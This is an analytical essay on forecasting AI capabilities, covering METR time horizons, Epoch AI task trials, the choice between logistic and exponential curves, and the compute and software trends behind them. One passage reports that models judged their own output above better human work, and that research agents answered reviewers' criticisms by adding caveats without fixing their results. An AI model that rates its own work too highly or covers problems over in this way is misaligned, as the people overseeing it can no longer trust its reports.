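Epoch AI tested models on work where its staff make more of those decisions themselves. Staff gave the models their own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. In an informal trial in February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In the larger test in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

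Hong tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in systems meant to check their own work.

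The average score can be 82% with no task up to standard because a report can meet most of an employer's requirements and still be unfit to publish. Pass rates can therefore stay at zero during years of improvement and then rise quickly. The average is the better guide to growth, though the evidence from it so far is mixed. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in a few weeks and OpenAI's gained none, even though both companies' models rose on the ECI.

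### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models rated philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did so less well than people. In the other, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

Even so, the designs had improved. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", but researchers can't calculate a doubling time from verbal ratings like these. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

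A more demanding trial gave agents a whole research project. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research questions. Agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer them. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

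The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course after that. Automated reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

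Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team includes well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, who acknowledge this and recruited colleagues with other views. The logs are stronger evidence than the reviewers' verdicts, because abandoning a good idea after one bad test is a mistake whoever the reviewer is. A single trial can only show the level of ability at one time.

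The best hint of growth in research judgement comes from interviews inside OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that researchers complained about agents' judgement and said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the main stage of training. These are recollections of a few ideas, and OpenAI has an interest in how they sound.

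### Naam's comparison and three objections

Naam compared the 80% time horizon on actual tasks at OpenAI with the horizon that METR's test would probably give the same models, and found a 33-fold gap. The same comparison for Google gives a ratio of 41. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, the ratios are 111 and 114.

Naam also compares the companies' internal figures with an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening.

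One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum concerns his use of the ECI to estimate METR horizons. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by about five and a half points for each doubling of the time horizon. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so the conversion would have to be off by about 28 points, or two years of progress at the recent rate, to explain the whole gap. METR also measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon directly, at about a working week for 50% success, which makes such a large error unlikely.

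Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's tasks suggest a lead, but one far smaller than a factor of 33. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research by August, compared with less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that estimate. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

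The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as making a bad idea work, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If 15% of requests at OpenAI were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. In the worked example, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at 94% of 15-minute tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so the impossible requests alone would cut its 80% horizon from one hour to 15 minutes. That would still leave a gap of about eightfold. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

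Nobody has published the share of these requests that a skilled person would complete. OpenAI could estimate it by giving a random sample to its own researchers.

### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on the rate of growth. The two bands have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale, exactly one doubling apart. In March the odds of success halved from the shorter band to the longer one. In October they fell by only 37%. A curve of METR's type through each pair of points gives these horizons:

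| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The level is clearly lower than on METR's tasks. At 50% success, 2.2 hours is about one eighteenth of the working week that GPT-6 Astra reaches on METR's test. The October figure at 80% success is also close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios.

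Whether growth is slower depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. At a 50% success rate, the horizon's doubling time is five months, within the range of about three to a little over five months that METR's data support. At 80%, the horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam. Agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so the curve of success rate against task length flattened and its 80% point stayed near where it was.

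The 80% row is much less trustworthy than the 50% row because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and a small change in either success rate would change it greatly. Impossible requests would also keep it low even if agents improved at everything else. Naam's widening gap may therefore reflect a real failure to become reliable, a limit on what anyone could achieve, or both.

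### Discounting a benchmark trend

A forecaster should use a direct measure of the work wherever one exists. The Remote Labor Index is such a measure for freelance projects, so METR's trend is unnecessary there. Without a direct measure, the forecaster should first decide what success rate the job requires. If people will check every result, 50% may be enough, but an agent working unattended needs at least 80% and often far more.

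The forecaster then divides the benchmark horizon by the gap at that success rate. For AI research, the gap is a factor of about 18 at 50% and about 33 at 80%; other occupations need their own figures. The forecaster calculates the date twice, once with the benchmark's doubling time and once with the doubling time seen on real work. The table does this for when agents could complete a 40-hour research task at OpenAI without help, starting from the two October estimates, 2.2 hours and 16 minutes.

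| Success rate | If real work keeps pace with METR's trend (3.6 months) | If real work keeps its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2028 | July 2028 (5 months) |
| 80% | December 2028 | early 2038 (19 months) |

The two dates at 50% reliability are six months apart, so an organisation whose staff will check the work can plan around 2028. The dates at 80% are more than nine years apart, and a forecaster who needs that level of reliability should give the whole range. No one has measured a growth rate for work that consists mainly of deciding what is worth doing, so forecasters shouldn't use METR's trend to set a date for it. Repeated trials like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, with more papers and newer models, could eventually provide that growth rate.

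## Fitting a curve and testing for a burst

The dates above all assume that growth stays exponential. AI might instead be on the steep part of a logistic curve, only a few doublings from its ceiling. Researchers have fitted both curves to METR's time horizons, and both fit the past data well. Their forecasts differ, so the useful test is how well each curve predicts the horizons of models released after it was fitted.

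### How long a ceiling stays hidden

As already noted, a logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by the fraction of its ceiling that it has reached. To see why, divide the logistic formula by that exponential, K · e^(r(t − m)), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and m the date of the inflection point:

1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − y(t)/K

The table shows this calculation for an early doubling time of 3.6 months. The last column shows how long the next doubling would take if growth continued at that moment's rate.

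| Share of ceiling reached | Time from inflection point | Logistic as share of exponential | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 months before | 98% | 3.7 months |
| 10% | 11 months before | 90% | 4 months |
| 25% | 6 months before | 75% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | at the inflection point | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 75% | 6 months after | 25% | 14 months |
| 90% | 11 months after | 10% | 36 months |

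A logistic curve goes from looking exponential to reaching half its ceiling in only about eleven months. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a model's measured time horizon too high or too low by a factor of two. The logistic doesn't fall that far below the exponential until its inflection point, at half the ceiling, so no single model's horizon could reveal the slowdown earlier.

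A series of models helps less than one might expect, because forecasters don't know the matching exponential in advance. They have to estimate it from the same points, so the fitted line tilts to follow them. Suppose a forecaster measured a perfect logistic curve without error, once every 3.6 months for the 22 months up to its inflection point, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. Every point would lie within 15% of the line. The forecaster would report an excellent exponential fit with a doubling time of 4.2 months, just as growth began to slow.

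Errors that affect only the newest models are a particular problem when testing for a slowdown, because a slowdown would appear first in those models. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. When estimates are this noisy, the longest are likely to be too high, and the longest tasks largely determine the horizons of the best models. One correction for this noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but hardly changed those of models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain. If it is right, the uncorrected figures could hide a 36% shortfall from the exponential trend, the same shortfall as a logistic curve with less than one and a half doublings left before its ceiling.

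The same arithmetic explains why METR won't estimate a ceiling. The ceiling equals the current horizon divided by the shortfall. If the best horizon is 40 hours and a fitted curve puts it 2% below the matching exponential, the ceiling is 2,000 hours. A shortfall of 10% gives 400 hours, and one of 20% gives 200. If the latest model lands slightly above the exponential, the calculation gives no ceiling. METR says that fitting a logistic curve to its left side alone can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings.

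### The case for levelling off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest argument that growth is about to fade. METR had reported in 2025 that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. In February 2026, the three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past.

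They also offered a reason to expect such a curve. On their account, ability first grew exponentially because companies trained larger models on more data, until the cost of doing so became prohibitive. Reasoning models then arrived and improved quickly, as new technologies tend to, which kept the total rising. Reasoning should level off in its turn. Their second model expresses this as a product:

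h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the time horizon and d the model's release date. The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow a logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Ge and colleagues multiply the two abilities because reasoning is no use without a strong base model but greatly improves one. In their fit to METR's data, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

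A theorem in the paper describes what happens when several logistic curves are multiplied together. It takes k curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before x = 0, all k factors are growing and f rises like e^(kx), an ordinary exponential. Between the first inflection point and the last, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). On a logarithmic chart, this looks like the rising half of an upside-down parabola, steep at first and flat at the top. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

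The growth rate in the theorem is proportional to the number of factors still growing. If three factors are growing and the doubling time is 4 months, it lengthens to about 6 months when the first factor levels off and about 12 when the second does, and growth stops when the third does. A forecaster with data from only the first stage would see no sign of the two slower stages that follow.

The theorem fits the record less well than the verbal argument does. It assumes that every factor is present from the start, so growth can only slow down, but the doubling time of METR's horizons fell from about seven months to under four. Growth can speed up only if a factor starts late, as reasoning does in the fitted formula, and the forecast then depends on whether another factor will do the same. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether another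 advance on the scale of reasoning is coming.

The airspeed record is an example of both outcomes. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the record as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. The sequence ended at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. A forecast that the record would stop at the propeller's limit would have been far too low, even though propellers did have a limit.

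### How the choice of error favoured the logistic

Ge and colleagues compared their curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is a typical miss in minutes. The spline version replaces the logistic curves with flexible ones pieced together from polynomials.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
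|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponential curves | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The simple logistic scores best by a wide margin, but it had an advantage because its parameters were chosen to minimise this score. METR instead chose its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to success rates on individual tasks. They acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's line. Every score also comes from the same data the curves were fitted to.

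Minimizing squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. On the task set the paper used, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173. A curve that predicts twice GPT-4's horizon is off by 5.4 minutes, which adds 29 to the sum of squares. A curve that is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is off by 17 minutes, which adds about 300. If the fit uses the logarithms of the horizons instead, the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

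A logistic curve that has its inflection point in June 2025 and passes close to the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would put GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute. That is too low by a factor of more than ten, but it barely affects the score because the miss is only five minutes. The errors in METR's measurements are ratios, such as a factor of two, so a fair comparison should count misses as ratios too. The simple logistic was in effect fitted to only the last year or so of data, and curves of many different shapes can fit so short a period.

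### The levelling-off forecasts against the models of 2026

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The simple fit's inflection point falls between them, at roughly 100 minutes, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

One model had already passed that ceiling. METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. The paper is dated seven weeks later, but its data end a month before METR's estimate. That estimate alone didn't refute the curve, because its 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

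Opus 4.6 made the case much harder to defend. METR put the model's horizon at 719 minutes, and even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was more than 50% above the ceiling. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces the estimate to 431 minutes. METR's most pessimistic combination of adjustments, which also corrects for noise and uses a different fitting method, gives 309 minutes.

METR's change of task set in January explains part of the difference. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the logistic curve's ceiling by as much would bring it to about 310 minutes. Opus 4.6 could therefore just fit under the ceiling if every adjustment favored the logistic curve. GPT-6 Astra could not, because its horizon of about a working week is 12 times the original ceiling and nearly 8 times the raised one.

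*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the simple fit first among premature predictions that a trend would level off, ahead of official forecasts that solar installation was about to stall and United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to steady. These examples are good warnings against assuming that a trend will level off as soon as it starts to look extreme. But a list of failures can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out those that came true.

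The two-part model should be judged separately because it predicted that growth would continue for longer. Ge and colleagues report that it nearly matches METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending that exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in their data, gives a time horizon of about six and a half hours in July. The reasoning factor can at most double after its inflection point in June, and base ability was by then well past its own inflection point. The ceiling is therefore around 13 hours, or somewhat more if base ability still had room to rise.

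GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is about three times that. Because the set of tasks is new and the estimates can be off by a factor of two, a threefold miss is damaging to the two-part model but less conclusive than a twelvefold one. The pace of growth is further evidence against the model, which predicted a marked slowdown by November. According to Faisal, the update by Kinniment and colleagues found that the exponential trend had not broken. The model's dates are very probably wrong, but its central idea, that growth will fade unless new advances keep arriving, could still be right with later dates.

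Ge and colleagues said they were only showing how fragile existing forecasts were, not offering a rigorous one of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still reports that the inflection point has passed. The existing forecasts were fragile, but there was no inflection point in June 2025.

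### Exponential, broken trend or superexponential

The old exponential also predicted 2026 poorly, but erred in the opposite direction. The next table starts from METR's January estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends several curves by ten months to September 2026. The leading model by then was GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours. The superexponential row is illustrative and assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

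| Curve | Horizon predicted for September 2026 | Measured horizon divided by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | at most 3.3 hours | 12 |
| Two-part logistic model | at most about 13 hours | 3 |
| Exponential since 2019 (196 days) | 16 hours | 2.6 |
| Exponential since 2023 (131 days) | 27 hours | 1.5 |
| Superexponential, starting at 131 days | 31 hours | 1.3 |
| Exponential since 2024 (89 days) | 57 hours | 0.7 |

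The long-run exponential underestimates recent AI capability by more than the usual measurement error. Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence that by early March, Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours.

The last three curves all come within a factor of two, so this test can't show which is best. It also covers only one model, with an approximate horizon measured on tasks that METR had changed in the meantime. It is still some evidence that the pace has changed since 2019.

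A more systematic test supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. Its researchers fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured its errors on the later ones. They then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until they reached the end of the series. This imitates real forecasting, where the later data aren't available. The researchers had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

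Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the first three measures best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. A single straight line fit WeirdML V2 best. METR's horizons are in logarithms, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The best fit to METR's data is therefore an exponential that was replaced by a faster one in 2024.

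Epoch AI tested these rankings by dropping individual models, or short stretches of the series, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as the best one on each measure, so the researchers could not precisely determine the present rate of progress.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test for a burst. First, the researchers already knew about reasoning models when they chose the candidate curves, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to draw a separate line for them. Second, none of the eight curves has a ceiling, and five of the smooth ones can only bend upwards, so only the curves made of straight segments could show a slowdown. The test is good evidence for a speed-up in 2024 but very little evidence about whether the faster pace will last.

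The scenario *AI 2027* included a superexponential forecast specific enough to check. A commenter replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, read its superexponential line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for the best model then available was 42 minutes. On that reading, the forecast was nearly six times too high, which is strong evidence against that line but not against gentler ones.

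Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether growth is still speeding up. METR's time horizons show no further change in pace. But METR also estimates a recent speed-up at Anthropic, which Mowshowitz puts at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and a straight line drawn after the 2024 break would have missed it.

Ten months is too short to distinguish a superexponential curve from a plain exponential. In the table, the superexponential curve that starts at 131 days is only four hours ahead of the plain exponential with the same start. By the middle of 2029, the superexponential curve would be infinite, while the plain exponential would have reached about 5,500 hours.

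Moss's analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates when four different curves would reach a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters use as the threshold for a fully automated programmer. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches it in July 2032. A quadratic that bends upwards reaches it in December 2029, and a power law in June 2030. A curve with a ceiling almost never reaches it, or even one month. All four did about equally well when Moss tested how well they predicted results left out one at a time. This test is easier than forecasting because each curve is fitted to results from both before and after the missing one.

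### Weighting the curves

A forecaster can apply these lessons by fitting several curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. They can fit the curves to all but the last six to twelve months of models and keep those recent models for testing. At least one curve needs to bend upwards and one needs to level off, because the test can only compare shapes that were included. The forecaster can then score each curve on the recent models and use the scores to weight the curves, instead of keeping only the best one.

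The example below applies this to four curves that start from Opus 4.5 with initially equal weights. A curve's miss is the number of doublings between its prediction for September 2026 and the measured 40 hours. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, each curve's new weight is proportional to e^(−miss²/2).

| Curve | Miss | New weight | Horizon in November 2028 |
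|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 196 days | 1.4 doublings | 13% | 260 hours |
| Starts at 131 days, ceiling of 2,000 hours | 0.6 | 28% | 940 hours |
| Doubles every 131 days | 0.6 | 28% | 1,800 hours |
| Starts at 131 days, each doubling 10% shorter | 0.4 | 31% | 800,000 hours |

By the same rule, the simple logistic, which missed by 3.6 doublings, would have kept less than one five-hundredth of the weight of the 131-day exponential. The logistic with a 2,000-hour ceiling loses no weight, because its predictions almost exactly match the plain exponential's until 2028. Later data can rule out a low ceiling, but they don't change the weight the forecaster gave to a high one.

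The forecaster should report the weighted median and the spread, not the average. The median here is 1,800 hours, close to a work-year. The average is about 250,000 hours, nearly all of it from the last row, whose figure amounts to ten human careers and means little on this scale. Before publishing, the forecaster should also refit each curve to all the data, including the models set aside for the test.

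The starting probability that growth will level off has to come from something other than the fitted curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that anyone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend should use Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's usual mathematical form, a trend that is *a* years old has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. Counting from 2019, AI's growth is about seven years old, which gives a 58% chance of five more years and a 41% chance of ten. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, the present pace is a little over two years old, and the chances fall to about 31% and 18%.

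The rule doesn't determine which start date is right, and the change it predicts could be a speed-up as easily as a slowdown. But it usefully limits confidence. Anyone who gives the present doubling time a 90% chance of lasting until 2031, or only a 5% chance, needs a reason based on what produces the growth.

Repeating the test every six months or so would catch some changes fairly soon. If the doubling time went back from 3.6 months to 7, then after about seven and a half months the horizon would be half what it would have been on the faster trend.

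## Checking what drives the growth and how long it can last

To judge whether a trend will last, a forecaster needs to know what produces it. AI companies improve their models by training them with more compute (calculation on computer chips) and by writing software that gets more out of each calculation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, a product known as effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

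### How fast each input is growing

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The figures for the two companies come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work* of 18 November, and the software estimate dates from 2025.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
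| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 times | 2.1 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Software efficiency | about 3 times | 7.6 months |

Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Each year, companies spend 3.5 times as much on training and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, so training compute grows just over fivefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

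Software efficiency is much harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that efficiency improves fourfold a year.

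The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach each level of ability, and finds that this amount halves every two months. That measures how quickly developers can match an existing model, which is probably easier than building the first one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. It adds that much of what is called algorithmic progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

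Training compute has grown at roughly the same rate since 2020, so it can't explain why time horizons began doubling about twice as fast in 2024.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of that speed-up. Companies began to use far more of it at about the time progress sped up, and the speed-up was greatest in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI points out that models also began to write out their reasoning and to use more compute on each question within the same few months, which makes the contributions hard to separate. Companies don't routinely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so the table can't include a comparable growth rate for it.

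The argument for a temporary burst depends on how little compute reinforcement learning used at first. Suppose a company uses 2% of its training compute for reinforcement learning one year and 20% the next, while its total training compute grows fivefold. Its compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold. But from 20%, the share can rise at most fivefold more. If it reached 80% the following year and total compute again grew fivefold, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 20-fold. After that, it could grow only slightly faster than the total.

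On this argument, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months once reinforcement learning takes a large share. Forecasters who made it in early 2026 expected growth to slow that year and return fully to the old pace in 2027.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. METR's doubling time for recent models was still roughly 3.6 months. The ECI rose 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's trends of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models.

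A gradual slowdown would be harder to detect in the time horizons. If growth had begun to slow in November 2025, on course to reach the seven-month pace a year later, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about 25 hours. The measured horizon was 40 hours, which is 1.6 times as long and within the usual error. The ECI is stronger evidence against the forecast, though neither measure rules out a return to the old pace in 2027. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than expected, or something else may have replaced it as the main driver of growth.

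If a burst of faster growth ends, the gains made during it remain. After two years, horizons that double every 3.6 months are about nine times as long as horizons that double every seven months, and nearly two years ahead of that slower trend. A forecaster who expects growth to return to its earlier rate should therefore lower the rate from the date of the expected slowdown, rather than lower the whole forecast to the old trend.

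### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 a single model seemed to exceed even the faster trend. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Opus 4.6, but did not release it to the public. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post written soon afterwards, used Anthropic's chart to estimate the model's score at about 161 on the company's own version of the ECI, eight points above Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 or 16 points a year, so the jump equalled about six months of ordinary progress.

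The apparent speed-up depended heavily on which model Anthropic chose as the start of the new trend. With Opus 4.5 as the start, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, but the steeper trend was then based on very few models.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd offered four explanations for the jump, each implying something different about the following year.

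| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Anthropic's growth returns to the industry's usual pace |
| An unusually large training run | The next models improve little until the normal growth of compute catches up |
| General skill at long tasks | Time horizons grow ever faster, and other abilities may not |
| AI speeding up AI research | Progress keeps getting faster on many kinds of task, and shows first in unreleased models |

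Todd thought the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's jump above Anthropic's old trend were chance, catching up and a large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can make such an increase in size early, but it can't repeat it every two months. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

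Progress over the following months counted against the idea that general skill had made time horizons explode. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into a horizon of 87 hours and calculated what would happen if it then doubled every month, which the post considered unlikely. The horizon would have reached about 2,800 hours by September, 70 times the 40 hours METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. According to the website Globaia, METR's longest reading in April was roughly 17 hours, which METR considered unreliable because it was near the limit of its tasks. Growth from 17 hours to 40 in five months is a doubling about every four months. A reader of Todd's essay had also questioned the reasoning behind the idea, arguing that a junior programmer who masters tasks lasting weeks doesn't thereby become able to guide a project lasting years.

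Globaia reports, however, that METR found growth of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own index since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. This almost exactly matches the lower of Anthropic's two estimates from April, so the faster growth had lasted another half-year. If growth had returned to 15 points a year after Mythos Preview, the average for the whole year would have been about 22, or 1.5 times the old rate. METR's estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a full return to the old rate is only just possible.

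Unreleased models account for much of the difference. Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could show a single step at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. This makes it less likely that one large training run explains the whole year, although such a run could still explain the size of the jump in April.

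Some evidence still supports the catching-up explanation. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The drop could mean that Anthropic started the period behind, or that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. METR allows for both explanations.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview and attributed the model's identifiable gains to human work rather than to AI speeding up research. METR tentatively attributes most of the faster pace in October to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments. A forecaster can accept that growth at Anthropic stayed fast for a year without deciding between these causes, but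 the cause affects how that growth would respond to a shortage of compute.

### If the growth of compute halves

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for such a shortage. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is software efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find, and the higher λ is, the more extra experiments help.

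Dividing the second equation by A shows that software efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so software efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at this rate:

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

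γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ stays constant, halving g halves the horizon's growth rate, which doubles its doubling time.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The line bent slightly downwards at the highest levels of compute. Because they tested only two families, they don't consider the evidence decisive.

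Halving a growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly multiple, so compute that had quadrupled each year would then only double. The table assumes a time horizon of 40 hours in December 2026 and a halving of the growth rate at the end of 2028.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Task length in December 2031 without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.6 work-years | 1.3 work-years |
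| 3.6 months | 2,080 work-years | 65 work-years |

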